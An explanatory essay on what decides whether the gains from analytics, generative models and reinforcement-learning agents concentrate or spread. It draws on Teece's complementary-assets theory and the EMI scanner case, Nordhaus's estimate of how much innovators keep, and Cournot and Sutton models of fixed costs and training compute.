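# What Decides Whether the Gains from a Kind of AI Concentrate or Spread

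## The question, and the three kinds of AI it compares

Some inventions make a few owners rich, and others mostly benefit the people who use them. Economists who study innovation want to know what determines both who profits from a useful invention and who controls how others may use it.

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question on a large scale. In a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) calculate that the biggest listed AI firms made up 30 to 40 per cent of the stock markets of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands at the end of 2025. The figure counts each firm's whole value, including Apple's phone business and Meta's advertising, so it measures the companies' size, not their earnings from AI.

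Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect a few large firms to dominate the making of the most capable models because those firms hold the complementary assets, meaning the things a developer needs besides the invention, such as computing power. A leaked Google memo of May 2023, which they discuss, argued instead that developers working in the open would overtake both Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Both could turn out to be right, because the memo was mostly about how cheaply outsiders could improve a model, while Azoulay and colleagues are mostly concerned with who will own the market.

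The answer may also differ from one kind of AI to another. A bank's credit-scoring model, a chatbot and a software agent that searches for apartments are all AI, but they need different inputs and very different amounts of money to build. A *paradigm* is a way of building AI that has its own inputs and costs. The three that matter most commercially are analytics, generative models and reinforcement-learning agents.

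### Capability, use, profit and control

At least four things can be concentrated: capability, use, profit and control. Capability is what a system can do, and it spreads when more organisations can build or run an equally good system. Use spreads when more people and firms use AI. Profit matters here mainly as *rent*, the profit beyond what is needed to keep labour and capital in their present use. Control is the power to decide what a system does, who may have it and when it changes.

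ChatGPT is an example of a service that reaches a large part of the world's population while most of its users pay nothing and a single company sets its rules. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of people is probably lower, since somebody with two accounts or several devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). More than 100 million users, or roughly one in twelve, pay for a subscription, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026).

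The four can also move at different speeds in one market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described the market for large language models twice, fourteen months apart. In September 2023 one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a clear technical lead. By November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers to the same request. The top model had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating the runner-up. Capability had spread, but OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than anyone else. Even that revenue brought little profit, according to many observers, who thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until price falls to cost, and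 most of the gain goes to customers. The market has changed a great deal since, but the episode shows that a large market share may not bring large profits.

Counting users is a crude measure, especially for agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates whether somebody can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. One firm may have a single cheap assistant and another may have thousands of the best agents, but a survey would record both as users. Numbers can partly make up for quality, since several limited agents sometimes outperform one better agent. This works best when the agents differ, because near-identical copies tend to duplicate each other's work, and the benefit of adding more can fall sharply.

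### Training, weights and inference

All three paradigms depend on *training*, in which a computer adjusts a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Generative models, agents and many analytics models are neural networks, which are connected layers of simple calculating units. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit's result affects the next. The weights are arbitrary at the start, so the output is useless. The computer feeds in an example, measures the error in the output as a number called the *loss*, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with an enormous number of examples. The weights and some other adjustable numbers are the model's *parameters*. Azoulay and colleagues give 175 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 and over 405 billion for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

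*Inference* means running a trained model to get an output. A developer pays for training once per model but pays for inference every time somebody uses it, and a model can be expensive to train and cheap to run, or the reverse.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. A developer's choice about whether to share the weights therefore affects who controls the model. Most of the leading laboratories keep their weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight model* lets others download the weights. Meta did this with Llama but kept some control. Korinek and Vipra note that its licence covered only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users.

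Sharp and colleagues do not think either arrangement is inherently fairer. Nobody can take downloaded weights away from a user, but the user has to find computing power and skilled engineers, and rich organisations have more of both. Hosted access removes that burden, but the customer then depends on a provider who can change the model or cut off the service, and who may not allow the customer to adapt the weights to private data.

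### What goes in and what comes out

*Analytics* means models trained on an organisation's own records to predict or rank one thing. A lender, for example, can train a model on its past loans, using each borrower's income, debts and payment history to predict whether they repaid or defaulted. The model then estimates the probability that a new applicant will default. Azoulay and colleagues describe the 2010s as the decade when prediction models became very accurate at jobs such as detecting financial fraud. A current example is Stripe Radar, which the payments company Stripe trains on the payments it processes to score card payments for fraud risk. Each model serves one purpose, so a retailer that wants to forecast demand can't use a fraud model and has to train a new one on its own sales data.

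A *generative model* learns from much broader material, including web pages, books, code, images and recordings. The developer breaks this material into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and trains a network to predict the next one. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 at a probability of 50 per cent and 0.11 at 90 per cent. This long first stage of training, called *pre-training*, produces a model that can translate, summarise or write code with very little further instruction. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers can also *fine-tune* it by training it a little more on data for a particular job. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a current generative model, and ChatGPT is the application, or program, through which people reach it.

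A *reinforcement-learning (RL) agent* takes actions over many steps, and its developer trains it by scoring the results. It trains in an *RL environment*, a simulated or real setting with tasks and an automatic grader. For a programming agent, the task might be to fix a bug in a piece of software. The agent opens files, edits code and runs the program, and then the grader runs a set of tests and gives a score of one for a pass and zero for a failure. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make the kinds of action that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to write down the correct steps, but somebody has to build a grader that can tell a good result from a bad one, which is fairly easy for software and much harder for, say, legal advice.

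One current product is dots, the assistants OpenAI introduced in September 2026. They run on GPT-6 Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser, according to *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. In one use listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, asks for a refund of the difference.

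GPT-6 Astra therefore appears twice, as the model behind ChatGPT and as the model behind an agent. Most agents on sale in 2026 are generative models that have gone through further RL training. Ordinary chatbots have usually had some RL training too, with people's ratings of their answers used as the score. Generative AI also overlaps with analytics, since a generative model can flag a suspicious payment if somebody describes to it what fraud looks like.

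A single product may depend on pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and analytics, so it makes more sense to compare these stages of work, and the inputs each needs, than to sort products into three kinds. Pre-training requires a great deal of computing power and broad data, the RL stage requires environments and graders, and analytics requires records that usually only one organisation has. A product's maker may be strong at one stage and have to buy another from a supplier.

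### From the chip to the user

Several industries stand between a chip and somebody's question to a chatbot. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, identified 1,246 companies worth more than $500 million each that produce AI, in 32 economies, and sorted them into five layers:

- Compute firms design, make or sell the hardware, above all chips.
- Infrastructure firms run data centres and rent out computing power as a cloud service.
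- Data-tool firms sell training data, labelling and the software that developers use to train and deploy models.
- Model firms develop general-purpose models.
- Application firms build models into products for users in fields such as health, finance and law.

Suppose a small law firm pays a monthly subscription for a program that drafts contracts. The program's maker pays a model developer for each request, the developer pays for space in a data centre, and the data centre's owner has paid for chips. These companies divide the subscription, and each one's share depends on how easily its customers could go elsewhere. If five models draft contracts equally well but only one company makes suitable chips, the chip company is in a much better position than any of the five model developers. Azoulay and colleagues worry most about the model layer, because every application needs a model, so a model's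 owner can limit what application makers do.

Many firms also work in more than one layer. Frost and colleagues found from the annual filings of the large listed American AI companies that they operated in two layers on average in the early 2000s and in three to four more recently. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon are now present in most or all of the layers. Chipmakers such as TSMC and SK Hynix have stayed specialised. OpenAI and Anthropic are leaders in models but sell little in chips or cloud services. This difference affects who earns what, because a company with several businesses can give away its model and make money on something else. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, lost little by releasing Llama for free.

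### A measure of concentration

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. The squares are 900, 900, 400 and 400, so the index is 2,600. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and one with very many small sellers scores close to zero. American competition agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated if it scores 1,000 to 1,800 and highly concentrated if it scores more.

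Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the shares would be 40, 30 and 30, and the index would rise by 800 points to 3,400, even though no customers had switched firms. In a market that is already highly concentrated, the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to increase market power. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.8 for the original market's score of 2,600.

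The same arithmetic works for other things that come in shares. Rishabh and Shreeti use it to see whether a country's AI industry sits in one layer or many. They write the shares as fractions and subtract the index from one, so zero means all the value is in a single layer and 0.8 means it is spread evenly over all five.

Of the four things that can concentrate, revenue is the easiest to measure. Shares of use are harder to measure because people often use several chatbots, and shares of profit are hard to calculate when some firms are making losses. Control has no units, which is one reason a large market share is not enough to show that a firm has power over how people use AI.

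### Six properties

Whether gains concentrate or spread depends largely on six properties, and each differs from one paradigm to another.

- **Fixed costs:** the more a developer has to spend before the first sale, the fewer firms can afford to compete.
- **Data:** a paradigm favours whoever holds records that rivals cannot get, unless public data or a modest amount of private data does nearly as well.
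- **Learning from deployment:** where use of a product yields data that improve it, an early lead in customers can grow into a lead in quality.
- **Ease of copying:** a technical lead earns money only until rivals match it, through their own research, open weights or *distillation*, which is training one model on another's outputs.
- **Adoption costs:** a business often has to reorganise its work before AI pays off, and those that can afford to do so may gain at the expense of those that cannot.
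- **Channels to customers:** a company whose phone, browser or office software people already use can put its own AI in front of them at little cost.

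## Who profits from an invention: imitation and complementary assets

Computing power, data and channels to customers are all complementary assets, and how much their owners can earn from AI depends partly on how easily rivals can copy a model. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, the economist David Teece combines complementary assets and ease of copying in one theory of who profits from an invention.

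The theory tries to explain why inventors often lose to companies that arrive later. Royal Crown, a small American drinks company, sold the first cola in a can and the first diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business after Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard entered the market. IBM's 1981 personal computer, by contrast, was a huge success even though it was built mostly from ordinary parts.

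### Teece's argument

Teece begins with *appropriability*, which is how well an innovator can stop others from copying, through law, secrecy or technical difficulty. Coca-Cola has strong appropriability because it can sell its drink everywhere and still keep the syrup formula secret. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems, has almost none, since anyone who knows the steps can use it. Patents usually protect less than people expect, because rivals can often design around them cheaply and infringement is hard to prove in court. Engineers' unwritten know-how is harder to copy than a formula because somebody has to demonstrate it.

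With strong appropriability, the innovator has time to correct mistakes and to build or buy whatever it lacks. Teece thinks this is rare. Usually rivals can copy, and then the outcome depends on the complementary assets, which he divides into three kinds:

- Generic assets serve many products. Ordinary factory equipment can make running shoes, apart from the moulds for the soles, so a shoe designer can choose among many factories.
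- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping needs trucks more than truckers need containers, because a truck can switch to flatbed trailers at low cost.
- Cospecialised assets and the innovation depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair facilities, and those facilities needed the engine.

The kind of asset matters because a supplier who builds something for one invention loses that investment if the invention fails or the two sides fall out. Few suppliers will take that risk without a guarantee. When Apple wanted Canon's help with a laser printer, it first had to commit to paying for a certain number of Canon's copier engines.

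The next step is to find out who already owns the specialised assets. An established firm that owns them can copy the invention and outsell the inventor, or it can charge for access. If one firm monopolised the assets and the invention were easy to copy, that firm could conceivably take all the profit. Heart pacemakers were easy to copy, so the companies with the best access to specialised marketing did best. An inventor can try to build the assets itself, but only if it has the money and can do so faster than its imitators. A partnership is also risky, because the partner may learn the technology and become a competitor.

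While a product is new, firms sell competing designs in small numbers, and general-purpose equipment is good enough. Once buyers settle on one design, firms compete on price and volume, and specialised factories and sales networks become much more valuable. An innovator can therefore be well ahead early on but lack the assets it needs later.

*Appropriating the Returns from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2008) sets out who profits from an invention, depending on how easily it can be copied and what type of complementary assets it needs. The paper treats specialised and cospecialised assets as one category.

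| | Generic assets | Specialised assets |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is easy | Customers keep most of the value (simple toys) | Owners of the assets take the largest share (the CT scanner) |
| Copying is hard | The innovator keeps most of the value (chip designers that hire outside factories) | The innovator and the asset owners share the value (biotechnology drugs) |

Gains spread most widely in the top left cell, where nobody has anything scarce to charge for.

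### The EMI scanner

Teece's main example is the CT (computed tomography) scanner, which measures X-rays passing through the body from many angles and uses a computer to turn the measurements into an image of a slice of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British electronics and music company. Schulz, Stein and Pelc (2021), in *How CT happened*, put the funding up to the first scan of a living patient, on 1 October 1971, at just £69,000. At a radiology meeting in Chicago in December 1972, EMI took several orders, each with a deposit of $100,000.

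EMI installed its first American scanners in 1973. Within a year or so Siemens, Hitachi and the American company Technicare had their own scanners, and General Electric (GE) began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI in market share, and GE soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in October 1979. That year, losses in the scanner business forced EMI to merge with Thorn Electrical Industries, which sold the business on 30 April 1980, much of it to GE.

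The theory explains this by two conditions: the scanner was easy to copy, and the complementary assets were specialised. According to Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, GE bought one of the early scanners, took it apart and designed around EMI's patents. The scanner was also far more complicated than ordinary hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing. GE and Technicare already had service staff, salespeople and a reputation among hospitals. EMI had none of these and was slow to see that they mattered. It also failed to make enough machines for the United States, where hospitals compete by buying the latest equipment. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think EMI should have licensed the scanner to GE.

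One company's failure proves little, but Schulz and colleagues list all twenty companies that entered the CT business in its first ten years. This is a better test because each company's earlier business was on record before anyone knew who would win. Eight came from outside medicine, four from drugs or nuclear medicine, and eight already made medical imaging equipment. By the early to mid-1980s the imaging companies had most of the market. The drug companies Pfizer and Searle had plenty of money and experience selling to doctors, yet neither sold more than about twenty scanners. Technicare sold many more, but its owner, Johnson & Johnson, sold it to GE in 1986.

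Besides their assets, GE and EMI differed in their scanner designs. GE stayed with a design that produced rings across the picture, and its engineers were the first to fix the problem. EMI chose another design and sold only 43 of the resulting scanners before it left the market. In 1978 federal guidelines on buying scanners cut American sales, which hurt small sellers most. Thorn EMI kept EMI's patents and eventually licensed them to every CT manufacturer for many tens of millions of pounds, though most of the profit from the invention went to other companies.

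### How much innovators keep on average

Hospitals and patients gained a great deal from the competition between GE and its rivals. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) tried to measure how the gains from innovation divide between producers and customers across American business outside farming. He counted only the profit from innovation above a normal, risk-adjusted return, so his measure is close to rent.

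Suppose a product costs $100 to make and sells for $100, and an invention cuts the cost to $90. Nordhaus uses α for the share of the saving that the innovator can keep. If α is 7 per cent, the new price is $90.70, so the buyer saves $9.30 and the innovator earns 70 cents. The innovator's share then shrinks as rivals imitate, patents expire or better products appear. Nordhaus assumes it shrinks at a steady rate λ, so after θ years it is αe^(−λθ). If λ is 20 per cent a year, a 7 per cent share falls to 2.6 per cent after five years and 0.9 per cent after ten.

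In an industry where innovation cuts costs at a steady rate of h a year, new savings keep arriving while the profit from old ones fades. Nordhaus shows that the profit margin over cost then settles at

μ = αh / (λ − h)

The term αh is the part of each year's new saving that innovators keep. Dividing by λ − h adds up what remains of earlier savings. The h is subtracted from λ because costs used to be higher, so older savings were larger than today's. In the paper's illustration, α is 20 per cent, λ is 8 per cent and h is 1.8 per cent, which gives a margin of 5.8 per cent. If α is 7 per cent, λ is 20 per cent and h is 1 per cent, the margin is below 0.4 per cent.

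To estimate α, Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept much of the value they created, margins would have risen sharply when productivity grew faster. They rose only a little, and α came out between about 6 and 10 per cent in eight versions of the estimate. He could not estimate α and λ together from the data, so he set λ at 20 per cent, in line with evidence on how long firms keep renewing their patents.

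He then combined a first-year share of 7 per cent with 20 per cent decay, economic growth of 3 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent, and concluded that innovators capture 2.2 per cent of the total value. The discount rate accounts for a dollar next year being worth less than a dollar today. A cost saving grows with the economy at 3 per cent, so after discounting, its value shrinks by about 7 per cent a year. The innovator's part shrinks by a further 20 per cent, or 27 per cent in all. A stream that starts at $1 a year and shrinks continuously at a rate x is worth 1/x. A saving that starts at $1 a year is therefore worth 1/0.07, or $14.29, and the innovator's part, which starts at 7 cents, is worth 0.07/0.27, or 26 cents, which is 1.8 per cent of the total. Nordhaus prints no formula for this step, but the result matches his 2.2 per cent if α, the first-year share, is 8.3 per cent,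 the average of his eight estimates, instead of the rounded 7. His lowest and highest results are 1.3 and 3.3 per cent.

The estimate is rough because profits and productivity both rise in booms, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of innovation, and because American figures leave out what American inventions earn abroad. The profit margin also covers every firm in the sector, so it includes GE's profits from scanners as well as EMI's. The 2.2 per cent is therefore best read as the share of the gains that producers as a group keep rather than pass on to customers, whereas Teece's theory is about which producers get that share.

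An average also hides large differences. Nordhaus contrasts drug companies, which seem to keep a substantial fraction of the value of new medicines, with farming, where productivity rose very fast but neither farmers nor the makers of their equipment became especially profitable. If the makers of ninety out of a hundred equally valuable inventions kept 1 per cent of the value and the makers of the other ten kept 13 per cent, the average would still be 2.2 per cent. The average therefore doesn't predict how much any particular AI company will keep.

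Nordhaus's calculation is still a useful check on high expectations. He found that the rise of close to $5.8 trillion in the value of computing and internet firms between 1995 and 2000 would be justified if the firms kept half or more of the gains from their very fast productivity growth. If they kept 7 per cent, the justified rise would be about $410 billion.

### The theory applied to generative AI

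Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply the two parts of Teece's theory to generative models. They think patents offer little protection against copying, because Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, in 2017, and patent offices work too slowly for such a fast-changing field. Secrecy protects developers better, because they can withhold their weights, training data and methods, and much of the skill of training a large model comes from trial and error that no textbook records. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the leading firms are well protected from imitation for now, but that this protection will weaken as engineers change jobs.

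They also describe what happened when secrecy failed. On 3 March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its first Llama model, somebody posted the weights online. Within a month outsiders had built several chatbots on them. By the end of that year, 30 per cent of the large language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still flocked to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as one would expect if something besides the model was scarce.

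Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets that could be scarce:

- the hardware and software for training
- the capacity to run a model for large numbers of users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models
- large amounts of training data that are not public
- data network effects, which come from learning from deployment

Of the six assets, computing power and private data are the stronger candidates for protecting a firm's profits. Rivals can use a published benchmark as easily as its maker can, so it is hard to see how a firm would profit from owning one. Safety procedures would keep rivals out mainly if regulators made them expensive. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with Europe's privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated. They say it is too early to tell whether feedback from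 users will produce network effects.

Azoulay and colleagues forecast an oligopoly in general-purpose models, with a few large sellers. New firms would mostly build applications on top of these models, much as software developers sell through the app stores of Apple and Google. One large company, most obviously Meta, could upset this by giving its models away to help its other businesses or to attract researchers. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because outsiders would still lack the computing power to train the next model, and the company could later stop giving its models away.

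However, OpenAI and Anthropic lead without a large chip or cloud business, which suggests that a company does not need to own the hardware to reach the front.

### Which asset will matter

The economist Joshua Gans agrees that rivals will match the models and that complementary assets give established firms an advantage, but he suspects that Azoulay and colleagues have picked the wrong assets. In the 1990s many people, including Gans, expected the telecoms companies that owned the lines into people's homes to win the internet economy, and regulators worked hard to open up those lines. The main winner was Google, which did not exist when the debate began. Gans thinks it won by solving the internet's biggest problem, which was that people could not find anything. He expects the winner in AI to be whoever solves AI's biggest problem. He does not know what that is, but his candidates include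 made-up answers and safety.

Hannah and Eisenhardt (2016), in *Value Creation and Capture in a World of Bottlenecks*, explain that a bottleneck arises when the performance, quality or availability of one component falls behind that of the others. In the American home solar industry, a lack of affordable finance for households held back growth at first. Bottlenecks can move. Chips may hold AI back one year and reliability the next, leaving a company that spent heavily on chips with an asset that no longer earns a rent.

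Gans's version is no easier to apply in advance, because the biggest problem is easiest to recognise after somebody has solved it. He also relies mainly on one case, which is weak evidence for his confidence that some firm always wins. Azoulay and colleagues cite him and accept that the decisive asset may not be visible yet. They would still expect an oligopoly, though perhaps one led by companies that don't exist yet.

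Teece also revised the theory in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), noting that the original dealt with a single product at a single level of an industry. A mobile phone depends on inventions by many firms, shared technical standards and applications that outsiders write. The owner of a platform such as an operating system wants those outsiders to compete with one another, so that none of them controls a part that everyone needs.

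General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, are used across much of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Teece argues that their pioneers typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value, because so much of it goes to the industries that use them. He infers that private firms will invest too little in them without government support. Firms may still invest a great deal. Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion by Azoulay and colleagues' estimate. This is compatible with Teece's claim, which is that investment will be too low relative to the benefit for everyone.

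Teece expected the most viable machine learning businesses to be specific to one firm, because an algorithm learns faster and more accurately with a narrow focus. That fits analytics, where the methods are often free and a company's own records are the scarce asset. But he did not anticipate generative models, in which one broadly trained model does a huge range of jobs. Even if the theory is right about assets in general, the next paradigm may not need the same ones.

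### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

More generally, the theory explains outcomes more easily than it predicts them, because economists tend to decide which asset was decisive after they know who profited.

Teece, writing in the mid-1980s when IBM was still doing well, attributed the success of the IBM personal computer to IBM's name, which assured software writers and shops that the machine would last. He described Microsoft as a small supplier that gained credibility from its contract with IBM. Two decades later, Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel applied the same theory and identified Microsoft as the winner, which licensed its operating system to IBM non-exclusively and then made it the industry standard. Both accounts are reasonable, and each credits the company that was ahead at the time.

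Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel's choice of cases is also a problem. They list eight innovators that lost to imitators, from EMI to the early online service Prodigy. Such a list cannot show how many innovators lacked the important assets and won anyway, as Google did without owning any lines into people's homes. Schulz and colleagues' evidence is more persuasive because they count every company that entered the scanner market.

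To make a prediction that others can check, a forecaster would have to classify the invention and the assets by measurement before the outcome is known. The forecaster could measure ease of copying by how long rivals took to match earlier models, and could classify an asset by its number of independent suppliers, the time and money needed to build a substitute, and its value in another use. These measures can conflict. Graphics chips look generic because they can be used to train anyone's model, yet in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that a shortage of such chips was one reason the company did not design its products to maximise use. Hannah and Eisenhardt's definition fits this case better than Teece's three kinds because it includes availability.

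The forecaster also has to name the outcome and a date. Azoulay and colleagues predict a highly concentrated market for models but give neither a threshold nor a year. A checkable version might be that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for model developers' revenue will exceed 1,800 in 2030. They would also need to define an entrant. They call OpenAI and Anthropic leaders in language models, but when they discuss who controls the key assets, they mostly mean the large, established technology companies. OpenAI's success supports the forecast if OpenAI is an established firm but counts against it if OpenAI is an entrant.

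Conditional predictions are easier to test because they do not require guessing how the technology will develop. In the same line of research, Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) predict that new and established firms will often cooperate when the new firms can protect their knowledge and the established firms hold the specialised assets needed to sell it. The prediction can be tested by counting alliances, and there were many in biotechnology.

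One could make a similar prediction for AI. If developers can keep the best models well ahead of rivals for years and computing capacity stays scarce, model developers and cloud companies should share the profits through long contracts. If rivals catch up within months and many suppliers rent out computing power, customers should get most of the gain. It would be evidence against the theory if a model developer in the second case still earned large profits for several years without owning some other scarce asset that the forecaster had named beforehand.

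## Fixed costs and computing power

Most of the cost of a new AI model comes before its first sale. For leading models, the research group Epoch AI put hardware at 47 to 67 per cent of the development cost, research staff at 29 to 49 per cent and energy at 2 to 6 per cent. A developer pays these costs whether the model has one customer or a billion, so economists call them fixed costs. They limit the number of suppliers, because each supplier needs enough sales to recover them.

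### How many firms a market can hold

Economists usually work out the number with a model of competition named after the French economist Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price settles where customers buy everything on offer. Suppose that price is a − Q, where Q is the total units sold and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Each unit costs c to make, and each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter.

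A firm that sells one more unit earns the margin, a − Q − c, but also pushes the price down by one on the q units it already sells. It therefore stops when the margin equals q. If n identical firms do this, Q is nq, and the margin and each firm's sales both come to (a − c)/(n + 1). Profit before the fixed cost is one times the other, or ((a − c)/(n + 1))². New firms enter as long as this covers F, so entry stops at

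n = (a − c)/√F − 1

With a − c set at 100, the formula gives these results:

| Fixed cost F | Firms | Price above unit cost | Units sold | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10 | 90 | 1,111 |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 2,500 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 10,000 |

No firm in the table earns a rent, not even the monopolist, because each firm's margin only just covers the cost of entry. Firms earn rents when the formula gives a fractional number of firms. When F is 1,600, it gives 1.5, so one firm enters, makes 2,500 and keeps 900 after paying F. A second firm stays out because the two would make only 1,111 each, which is less than F.

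The number of firms a market has room for depends on F relative to its size. With four times as many customers, profit before the fixed cost is four times as large for any given n, so at an F of 400 the market has room for nine firms instead of four. If F stayed the same, a fast-growing market would attract more and more suppliers.

### When firms choose how much to spend

In *Sunk costs and market structure*, the economist John Sutton (1991) separated the set-up costs that a technology imposes on every firm from the costs that firms choose, such as advertising, to make customers prefer their product. As a market grows, a firm gains more by outspending its rivals in this way, so F can rise along with the market and leave no room for new firms.

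A simple version of the argument shows how. Suppose customers together spend S. In Cournot competition among N equally good firms, each makes S/N² before fixed costs. Let β be the percentage by which F must rise to make a product 1 per cent better. Being 1 per cent better than its rivals adds 1 per cent of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ to a firm's profit and costs it 1 per cent of βF. Firms improve their products until the gain and the cost are equal, and new firms enter until F equals S/N². Putting the second condition into the first gives

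β = 2(N − 1)²/N

The number of firms does not depend on the size of the market, S. If β is 1, the market holds two firms, and if β is 4.5, it holds four. When spending in the two-firm market grows from 400 to 1,600, each firm's fixed cost rises from 100 to 400 and no third firm enters.

Sutton compared twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Markets for products sold with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, could have many sellers in a large country, while markets for heavily advertised products tended to stay concentrated no matter how many people bought them.

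Developers of generative models also choose their fixed cost, F, and can roughly predict how much a model will improve with more computing power from regularities called *scaling laws*. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year over fifteen years, and spending on it by a factor of about 3.1 a year. By Sutton's reasoning, a bigger market for AI would not necessarily support more leading developers.

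The formula does not settle how many firms there will be, since nobody has measured β for AI. Each extra dollar of training buys a smaller improvement than the one before, which makes β high and favours more firms. Customers' insistence on the best model has the opposite effect. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, build a theoretical model in which a firm with a small lead can set its price low enough to shut out all its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still sell leading models, but the result is a reason not to infer from the number of firms today that several will survive.

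Sutton's argument also applies less well to simple jobs. Once a model sorts email so well that customers would gain nothing from a better one, the market for email sorting starts to look like the market for salt.

### What each kind of AI costs to build and run

Analytics usually has the smallest fixed cost. A lender can train a model of loan defaults on an ordinary server, though it has to pay again for every new thing it wants to predict. The recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks are the big exception. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that these systems took up about half of Meta's AI computing power in mid-2025. By the end of that year, Meta owned the equivalent of roughly 2.3 million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit of computing power. A tiny improvement in predicting clicks is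 worth a great deal to a company with billions of users, so Meta has good reason to keep spending.

For generative models, Korinek and Vipra distinguish a very large fixed cost for pre-training, a much smaller one for fine-tuning the model to each use, and a low cost for each answer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Spread over a million customers, that would be $130 each, and over a hundred million it would be $1.30. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o output, which was probably close to the cost of running the model. The same model can also check code, edit prose and plan holidays, so its developer recovers one fixed cost from many industries. Economists call the advantage of spreading a fixed cost over more customers economies of scale, and the advantage of spreading it over more uses economies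 of scope. Both favour large firms.

RL agents add costs at both ends. During training the agent attempts each task many times, and the developer pays for every attempt, including the failures, as well as for building the tasks. Chips also do this work less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of training as

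cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of a chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

By Epoch AI's count, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, in February 2025. The cost of a run that size depends on utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. The chip in Denain and Wu's calculation has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. At 10 per cent, which is more typical of reinforcement learning, the same number of operations costs $562 million.

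Once the agent is on sale, it may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and each step uses computing power. A job like that uses much more computing power than a chatbot's answer.

### From one leader to sixteen laboratories, and since

Korinek and Vipra found a single leader in 2023, as one might expect when the fixed cost is high and copies are cheap. At the end of that year, OpenAI's models brought in 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, 39 per cent through OpenAI and 30 per cent through Microsoft. But by November 2024, competition among sixteen laboratories had pushed prices close to running costs, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under twenty months.

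Prices that cover only running costs can't last, because no developer earns back the fixed cost F. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of internet platforms, when many firms lost money in the hope of being among the few survivors. Some AI developers gave up quickly. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a start-up called Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for this deal and others like it. They expected the number of viable developers to shrink if costs grew faster than the market, but did not know which would grow faster. A rich newcomer could still get in, as xAI did. Its Grok-2 ranked third on a popular leaderboard within seventeen months of the company's founding.

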